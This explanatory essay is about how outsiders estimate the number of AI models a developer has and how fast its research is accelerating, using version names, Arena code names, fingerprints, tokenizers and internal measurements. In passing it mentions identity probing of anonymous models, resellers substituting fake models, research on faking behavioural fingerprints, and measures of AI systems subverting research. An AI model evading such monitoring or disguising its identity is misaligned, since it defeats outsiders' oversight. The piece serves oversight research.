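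Outsiders could once compare the date in a Claude model's name with its release date. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has the date 1 October 2025 in its name, and Anthropic released it on 15 October. The 14-day gap is a kind of pipeline time, although the date in the name may not mark the end of training. Outsiders can no longer make this comparison for new Claude models.

A single model can also have several names, so counting names can overstate the number of models. Haiku 4.5 has four names: one on Anthropic's own service, slightly different ones on Amazon's and Google's, and a short alias without the date.

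One name can also cover several models. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" in June, August, October and November 2026.

OpenAI's version numbers also have gaps. Between September and November 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but no GPT-6.1 Astra. Its image models went from version 2 to 2.5 to 2.6. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI trained the missing versions and shelved them or skipped the numbers. The wartime analysts had enough chassis numbers to measure such gaps, but a family of AI models has only a few version numbers.

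Even if public version numbers had no gaps, they would be a poor basis for an estimate because they aren't a sample. Outsiders can list every public release, so they don't need to estimate how many there are, and models that the developer keeps to itself can't appear on the list.

### Build numbers

Apps and developer tools have build numbers, which usually rise with each release. Any user can check the number of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's documentation gives version 2.1.128 as the minimum for one setting, and a guide by VelvetShark gives 2.1.281 for another. If Anthropic skipped no numbers, the second build came 153 builds after the first. With the release date of each, an outsider could calculate the rate of release, as the analysts calculated the rate of production for tyres.

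That rate would measure work on the tool, not on the models. A new build may only fix a spelling mistake in a menu, and Anthropic can put a new model on its servers without changing the tool.

Some build numbers are date codes. An early version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, was numbered 0.0.2505302325 because OpenAI released it on 30 May 2025 at 23:25. An analyst who mistook this for a serial number would conclude that OpenAI had made about 2.5 billion builds.

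### Fingerprints and request identifiers

Some model services return a short code, called a system fingerprint, with every answer. xAI's *Fingerprint* describes it as identifying the current configuration of the company's servers, and Microsoft tells customers to watch it for changes. A customer who records five different fingerprints in a month knows that the service used at least five configurations. But a new configuration could mean a new model, a software fix or a different kind of chip.

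Request identifiers would reveal much more if they ran in order. A customer could send one request at noon and another at 12:01, subtract the first number from the second, and learn how many requests the company received in that minute. OpenAI gives each request an identifier so that its support staff can look it up, but it doesn't describe the identifiers as sequential. If they are random, an outsider can't work out the total from them. Repeat sightings don't help either, because no two requests share an identifier.

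### Credit lines in public software

AI coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision, often label their work. Programmers save each change to a project as a "commit" with a short message, and Claude Code by default adds a line to that message that names Claude as co-author. Anthropic's example of this line includes the model version, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone can read these lines in public projects, so an outsider can see roughly when programmers adopted each version.

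Users can turn the credit off, though, and other tools have different defaults. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), Codex added no credit to commits until early 2026. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows that Codex adds a credit only if the user enables a feature, and the default credit doesn't name the model version.

These defaults greatly affect the counts. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code projects. In data up to autumn 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code but only 843 by Codex. In a separate count of pull requests (proposed changes that a project's owners can accept or reject), Codex had the most of any agent and Claude Code had hardly any.

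They found the Claude Code commits in two ways. A search for Anthropic's address as the author found 28,154, and a search for credit lines in the messages found about 844,000. The two searches had 21,971 commits in common. If they were independent, the method of repeat sightings would give a total of

28,154 × 844,000 / 21,971 = about 1.08 million.

This is probably too low. A user who turns off the credit line usually also commits under their own name, so neither search finds the commit.

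Coding agents leave other traces, such as the instruction files programmers write for them. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude's configuration files in 21,078 projects, but could not attribute any commits to Claude in more than a third of them. Some of the programmers may have stopped using Claude, and others had presumably turned off the setting that credits it in commits.

Some programmers keep an agent's files out of the public copy of a project, but the files still appear in the project's public list of exclusions. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that this list was the only file-level sign of an agent in 12 per cent of new projects. Using every kind of trace, they detected agents in 72 per cent of projects started after August 2025 and 26 per cent of older ones. In an earlier paper, *Promises, Perils,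 and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the same group had estimated the share at 15 to 19 per cent of projects in October 2025.

Adoption has clearly grown, but credit lines are a poor measure of how much code agents write. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of 22,854 popular projects in October 2026, reports that the lines capture only part of the work because tools and projects differ in whether they add them. Counting credit lines also ignores the size of each commit, which can range from one line to ten thousand.

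### Twenty-seven hidden models

The nearest thing to a count of a developer's hidden models comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names, which the site shows to visitors.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, used this to find out how many unreleased models each developer was testing. Their method was simple:

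1. Between January and March 2025, a program took part in 5,864 of these contests.
2. It asked the models "Who are you?", sometimes adding a request to name only themselves and who had trained them.
3. It then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie so as not to disturb the rankings. The site also discards votes from contests in which a model reveals its identity.
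4. The researchers recorded each code name and used the answers to assign it to a developer.

The researchers attributed 27 code names to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. All of Meta's were active in March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. In about 500 further contests on a separate ranking for models that can interpret images, the researchers found another 16 Meta names, for a total of 43. They could not identify the developers of 14 other models.

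Code names have no useful order, so the German tank formula doesn't apply, but repeat sightings can be used to estimate how many names the search missed. The model called "kronus" identified itself 73 times, and 23 of Meta's 27 names turned up at least four times. Two appeared only once and two only twice. A standard formula from ecology estimates the number of unseen species as the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 missed name, for a total of about 28. The search probably found nearly all of Meta's entries on the main ranking, unless the site showed some of them very rarely or for only a day or two.

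Seven of the names had numbers, from unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7 with no gaps, so the German tank formula gives an estimated total of 7 + 7/7 − 1 = 7.

One of the unidentified models was named "anonymous-engine-1". Meta had an "anonymous-engine-2", so the count of 27 for Meta may be slightly too low. Another three were named "dasher", "dancer" and "prancer", after Santa's reindeer, and probably came from a single developer.

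Asking a model who made it is not very reliable. Some entries named OpenAI or Google as their maker, but the researchers recognised them as the website team's own routers, which pass each question to another model. An Amazon model, "raspberry", usually withheld its maker's name and gave it only three times. Llama's weights are public, so another company could have built a model on Llama that still named Meta as its maker.

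Different code names can also refer to the same model. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model under separate names to see whether their scores would differ. So some of Meta's 27 entries may have been identical or nearly identical models.

### The operators' reply

Singh and colleagues were mainly interested in fairness. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. In their test, two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

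LMArena, which runs the website, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It calculated that testing 50 variants would raise the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that every developer could enter as many models as the site had room for, and that large companies entered more because they built more.

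They also denied that the policy was unstated. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published rules allowing developers to test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately.

The reply is fair on some points, since the researchers' largest estimate of the advantage came from a simulation and depended on how much they assumed the variants would differ. However, a developer can exploit random variation between identical copies by choosing the copy with the higher score, at least until enough new votes arrive.

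LMArena's operators did not dispute the figure of 27. It is plausible, since they reported in spring 2025 that they had run more than 300 evaluations of models before their release.

A public label on the ranking could also be misleading. In April 2025 it emerged that the Llama 4 model Meta had entered under a public name was not the one it released. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes the ranking's operators as saying Meta should have made it clearer that this was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

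Arena has since changed its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. It also keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that gives the public early access to a model on the site must confirm in writing that it will release that same model.

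Singh and colleagues had also asked for a limit on private entries, perhaps three at a time per developer, and for the site to publish every result. Arena has adopted neither proposal. It explicitly allows several variants, shares the results of anonymous tests only with the developer, and then removes the model. Every anonymous model still has its own label, so outsiders could in principle repeat the count, though developers could prevent this by training their models not to name their maker.

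### An invented example: v2, v4 and v8

Names of unreleased models can also escape when a developer publishes code that mentions them. Suppose, purely as an invented example, that a leaked file mentions models called v2, v4 and v8. With three numbers and a maximum of 8, the German tank formula gives

8 + 8/3 − 1 = 9.7,

or about 10 versions. The 95 per cent range runs from 8 to 19.

The calculation is correct, but the result means very little because the three names are not a random sample. Programmers delete old names from their code and add new ones, so recent versions are more likely to leak. If the chance of leaking rises in proportion to the version number, the best estimate falls to about 9. But the developer may have a v9 and a v10 that this code doesn't use yet. The names also come from one file, so they are not independent sightings.

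Skipped numbers could matter more. All three numbers are even, which might be chance, and three names are far too few to tell. But if the developer uses only even numbers, v8 is the fourth version, and the same formula gives a total of about 4. Companies also skip numbers to match a competitor or to make a small improvement sound large.

The biggest problem is that the amount of work behind each version varies. One Panther tank took roughly as much steel and labour as the next, so twice as many tanks meant about twice as much production. A new model version might take months of training on thousands of chips, or a few hours of adjustment to an existing model. Llama 4 was a single version number, but Meta entered at least two dozen variants for testing just before its release. An outsider who learned that a company had reached v10 could not tell whether it had trained ten models or several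 hundred.

### Copies need no new number

A version name doesn't show how many copies of a model are running. Each new tank a factory built got a new chassis number, but a developer can make another copy of a model just by copying a file, and the name stays the same. Anthropic could run Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten servers or ten thousand under that same name.

Version labels can't show how much AI a company is using. The number of copies a company can run depends on its chips, so the serial numbers on its hardware would be a better guide than any label on the model. Agents make usage even harder to estimate, because one copy of a model can work on many tasks at once.

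### Recognising a model by its behaviour

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a service has changed its model even when the label stays the same. One reason to check is that a company hosting someone else's model can save money by quietly substituting a smaller one, or a "quantized" copy that stores the weights less precisely.

Gao and colleagues' *Model Equality Testing* (2024) was an early general approach. A tester sends the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The test needs many answers because models answer partly at random, so a single different answer doesn't show that the models differ.

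*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers send only the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They do this several times on each of two occasions and average the reported logarithms for each token.

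The averages always differ slightly, because the figures vary with the hardware and the server's other requests. To check whether a difference is too large to be chance, the researchers pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and measure the difference again. They repeat this many times. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the random ones, something has probably changed.

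They tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for *Model Equality Testing*. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year instead of $146.

They then monitored 189 model services from ten companies for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes at six of the companies, or slightly more than one a year for each of those six companies' services. Developers don't always announce such changes, but the total isn't a count of new models, because the method can't distinguish a retrained model from new server software. Anthropic warns that new server software can slightly alter a Claude model's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

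A developer can also withhold the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, reported them, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters its answers. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as others that use only the answers, and its developers tried it on 131 services.

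Other recent work looks for specific kinds of change or deception:

- Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, detected changes of model, version and server software in controlled tests. They also found that the same model behaved differently at different hosting companies.
- *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from OpenAI's own.
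- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is for models with public weights, where a tester can run a genuine copy for comparison.

When a model's weights are secret, a tester without an independent copy can at best compare a service with the developer's own, or with the same service at an earlier date. This can expose a dishonest reseller or an unannounced update, but testers learn nothing about models that the developer has never made available. A determined cheat may also be able to pass, since *API-TAIL* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, cites research showing how to fake a model's behavioural fingerprint.

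### What a tokenizer reveals

A language model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens before the model processes it, contains an ordered list that outsiders can analyse. Most developers build a tokenizer by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the most common neighbouring pair in a large collection of text. In English, "t" and "h" would join early. The list gives these joins in the order they happened, so it records which pairs were most common.

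Hayase and colleagues' *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate what kinds of text the developer used. An invented example shows the idea. Suppose one pair of letters appears 30 times per thousand in English and 10 times in German, while another appears 10 times in English and 40 times in German. If the tokenizer joined the first pair before the second, the first must have been at least as common in the whole collection. Writing x for the share of English,

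30x + 10(1 − x) ≥ 10x + 40(1 − x),

which means that x is at least 0.6. The text was therefore at least 60 per cent English. A real tokenizer has many thousands of joins, and each one narrows the range a little more.

The method accurately recovered the proportions for tokenizers that the researchers had built from known mixtures. They also applied it to commercial tokenizers, and estimated that 39 per cent of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English and that about 60 per cent of the text used to train GPT-3.5's and Claude's was computer code.

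These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta had built Llama 3's tokenizer by extending the one from GPT-3.5, so part of the Llama 3 tokenizer's list reflects text that OpenAI chose.

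## Could outsiders use such labels to judge how fast AI research is moving inside a company?

AI developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If better models speed up this research, progress could feed on itself, and outsiders would like some warning. They mainly want to know three things about a developer:

- how much of its research AI systems now do;
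- how much faster its models are improving;
- how far its best internal model is ahead of the best one it has released.

None of these is a count of items. Suppose a developer numbered every model it trained, and an outsider learned that the newest was number 412. The outsider would know the exact total, but not whether people or AI agents had done the work, or whether model 412 was any better than model 411.

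### A measurement from the inside

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives one fairly independent figure for the speed-up, though only for Anthropic. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

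This is a weaker yardstick than the Speer Ministry figures were for tanks. Other ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not be typical of research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

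"Twice as fast" can also mean several things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping the researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. They must improve three times as fast if they normally account for half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
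2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the improvement, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

A company could therefore truthfully report a speed-up of 2, 3 or 10. Outsiders also disagree about how to convert one measure of speed-up into another. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that progress would double if labour were about 5 times as fast. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which Redwood interprets as labour being about 40 times as fast. So even an outsider who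 knew exactly how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working could not be sure how much faster its models were improving.

### Release dates

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) compares the jump between them with the earlier trend and estimates a speed-up of 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on where the analyst starts the new trend. The estimate varies this much because there are so few releases.

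The next Opus model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend. Anyone who followed only the Opus models would have seen no acceleration.

Another reason the time between releases is a poor guide is that developers work on several models at once. If a company starts a model every two months and spends a year on each, it will release one every two months. If it doubles the number of teams, releases will come twice as often, though each model still takes a year. A company can also delay a finished model for safety tests or because it lacks the chips to serve customers.

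Outsiders who rely on release dates will miss models that a company doesn't release. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compares this with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, and suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 back because it was too specialised or too dangerous. Anthropic's report was also out of date when it was published, since it covered events only up to 15 July.

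Including internal models also changes the estimate of speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with one jump at Mythos, but that pattern no longer fits once Anthropic's internal models are included.

### Results from unreleased models

Developers sometimes publish work by models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) credits an internal Claude model with finding the core of a new method for a famous logic problem without human input on 16 October. An outsider can infer that Anthropic had a model this capable by that date. The paper came out the same month, so the information was at most 15 days old when published, about as recent as that in the later V-2 reports.

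In August, Anthropic had published a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. An employee who was not a mathematician asked a model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. On a second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and proved a new, more limited result. Anthropic calls the model only "an unreleased research version of Claude", so outsiders can't tell whether the same model produced the October result.

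Such results set a minimum for what a company's models can do, as a captured tank's serial number does for production. They are a biased sample, because companies choose what to publish and rarely describe their failures. A year with few published results could mean that the models are weak or that the company is withholding results. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, whereas testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips.

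### Computing capacity

Nvidia's sales figures cover the whole industry. For a single developer, outsiders can look at revenue, because more of it pays for more chips. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading developers' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

This apparent acceleration in the total could occur even if no company's growth sped up. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at 10 times. If one company's revenue grows 3.5-fold a year from 10 billion dollars and another's grows tenfold a year from 1 billion, their combined revenue rises 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second. The rate increases because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

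More chips don't necessarily mean more research either, since a company uses some of them to serve paying customers. Research can also speed up without more chips. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so an outsider who tracked only compute would probably have missed it.

Important work can also need too little computing power for any count of chips to reveal it. The model behind the August result wrote 31 million tokens. One GPU could write that many in under an hour at 9,228 tokens per second, the faster of the speeds that Epoch cites for a single GPU. Anthropic's model is probably much slower, but even at a hundredth of that speed, one chip would finish in about four days.

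### AI-written code

Developers' own statements are the most direct public evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An outsider can safely infer that AI now does most of the coding at Anthropic, but the company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

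As with the V-1, counting one component is misleading when something else is in short supply. Code is one component of AI research, but what's scarce might be chips for experiments, good ideas or people to review the code. Suppose a project takes 16 hours, half of it coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The project now takes nine hours, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

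Thomas Kwa of METR reverses this argument. If every project needed the same amount of code as before, and the other half of the work was no faster, engineers could not even double their code output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that AI has sped up the other work too. Kwa thinks it plausible that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

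Another explanation is that engineers now write more code for each idea. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, as a post from Redwood Research points out. The post's guess is that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive. The number of lines doesn't show which explanation is right.

Asking employees doesn't settle the question either. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic researchers estimated that Mythos Preview gave them about four times the output they would have had without AI, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. Cotra cites more recent informal estimates from Anthropic staff of around 12 times. METR (2026) found in a wider survey that people reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates.

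Experiments have the opposite problem. In one METR trial, developers submitted tasks and then did some of them without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, so it probably underestimated AI's benefit.

### Labels for agents

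A developer could also design labels and records specifically so that outsiders can check them.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session with Claude. Someone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it misbehaves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to link an agent's actions to the person or company responsible for it.

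Counting these identifiers would show how many agents a company used, but not how much research they did. The August result would have counted as about 60 agents, each given the same weight as an agent that renamed a file. The identifiers would be more useful for looking up work in a developer's logs. If the developer logged which agent ran each experiment or made each code change, which model the agent ran on and who approved the work, an inspector could pick some entries at random and trace how the work came about.

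### Measuring the share of research

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tries to use internal records in this way. The paper reports what share of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the research share. Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude studied how staff had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated AI's part in it on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy.

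By August, Claude was leading about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least an equal collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work, but no type of work was fully autonomous.

There are so many tasks that, if they were a simple random sample, chance would shift the 26 per cent by less than one percentage point either way. Errors in the ratings matter far more. If Claude wrongly rated as AI-led one in ten of the tasks that were not, the true share would be about 18 per cent. An outside team could test this by rating 300 of the tasks itself, which would give the share to within about five points. It would still miss work that leaves no written trace, such as a conversation in which two people decide what to try next.

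*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and argues that none is adequate alone. The measures include how researchers spend their time, which actions AI may take without approval, how often AI systems try to subvert the research, and what share of research spending goes on computing. Computing's share should rise as AI replaces people, but it can also rise for other reasons. If a company spends 9 billion dollars on computing and 1 billion on staff, computing's share is 90 per cent. Doubling the computing budget for one large training run would raise it to about 95 per cent, even if AI did no more of the research.

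Using public sources, outsiders could begin with two of the 14, the number of researchers and the division of computing power. Most of the others require the company's help.

### Publishing the loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits to it. Kaplan (2026) responded in December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that developers rarely share such data.

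Kaplan also explained why loss would make a poor limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A Japanese news site, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about the same | 133 |
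| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3. An outsider who had only the losses would have ranked these models in the wrong order and seen no progress among the three Claude models.

Developers could lower or raise a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. A limit on loss might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be riskier. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' losses fall, but not the losses themselves.

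Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides evidence of how much the later training matters in models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. It's unclear whether this holds for secret models, but if it does, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

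### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

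New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models by the time they put it on the European market. That deadline may never arrive for a model that a company keeps for its own research.

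None of these rules requires a developer to publish how much of its research AI does, or how much faster its models are improving.

### Can outsiders get a useful warning?

Outsiders have detected an acceleration in AI progress from test scores alone. Epoch AI found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, starting in April 2024. But models trained to reason step by step were on the rise around the same time, so the faster progress was not in itself evidence that AI was doing the research.

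Mowshowitz thinks the more recent acceleration was visible too, and that METR's finding was unsurprising because it matched both the progress of released models and what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying.

If METR is right, other outsiders' estimates were much too low. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. METR's central estimate is that progress was 1.9 times as fast, with 80 per cent of the increase due to AI, which implies that AI alone made it about 1.7 times as fast. Part of the difference may be real change between the two dates, and METR's wider range includes 1.1.

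Those who favour disclosure argue that outsiders can't see the decisive evidence. Anthropic says public tests can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. Redwood Research wants credible measurements from inside the companies, and Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Much of what outsiders infer already relies on disclosure. Kwa's argument, for example, depends on a number that Anthropic chose to publish.

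Written disclosure can mislead as well. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on unpublished evidence, did not adequately support its conclusion. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Only someone with access to the private version could have noticed the difference. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by July.

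The most serious objection to giving outsiders that access is that a developer's internal data could show a competitor which methods work. Pachocki admitted that even a loss curve gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Chan and colleagues suggest reporting sensitive measures confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals protect less when few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

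The assessments themselves would need few staff. METR's took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks, so repeating it twice a year at four companies would take four or five full-time staff. Access on that scale is at least conceivable, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it had already examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some measures would be a greater burden on the companies. Tracking how researchers spend their time, for example, needs new software and raises privacy concerns.

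Any measure also becomes less reliable once a company has a reason to change it. If a regulator limited the share of AI-led research, a company could have an employee click "approve" at each step and call the work collaborative. If it limited the share of AI-written code, engineers could retype a few lines. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators could choose tasks from the logs and ask the employees involved what they had actually done, which would be much harder to fake than a percentage.
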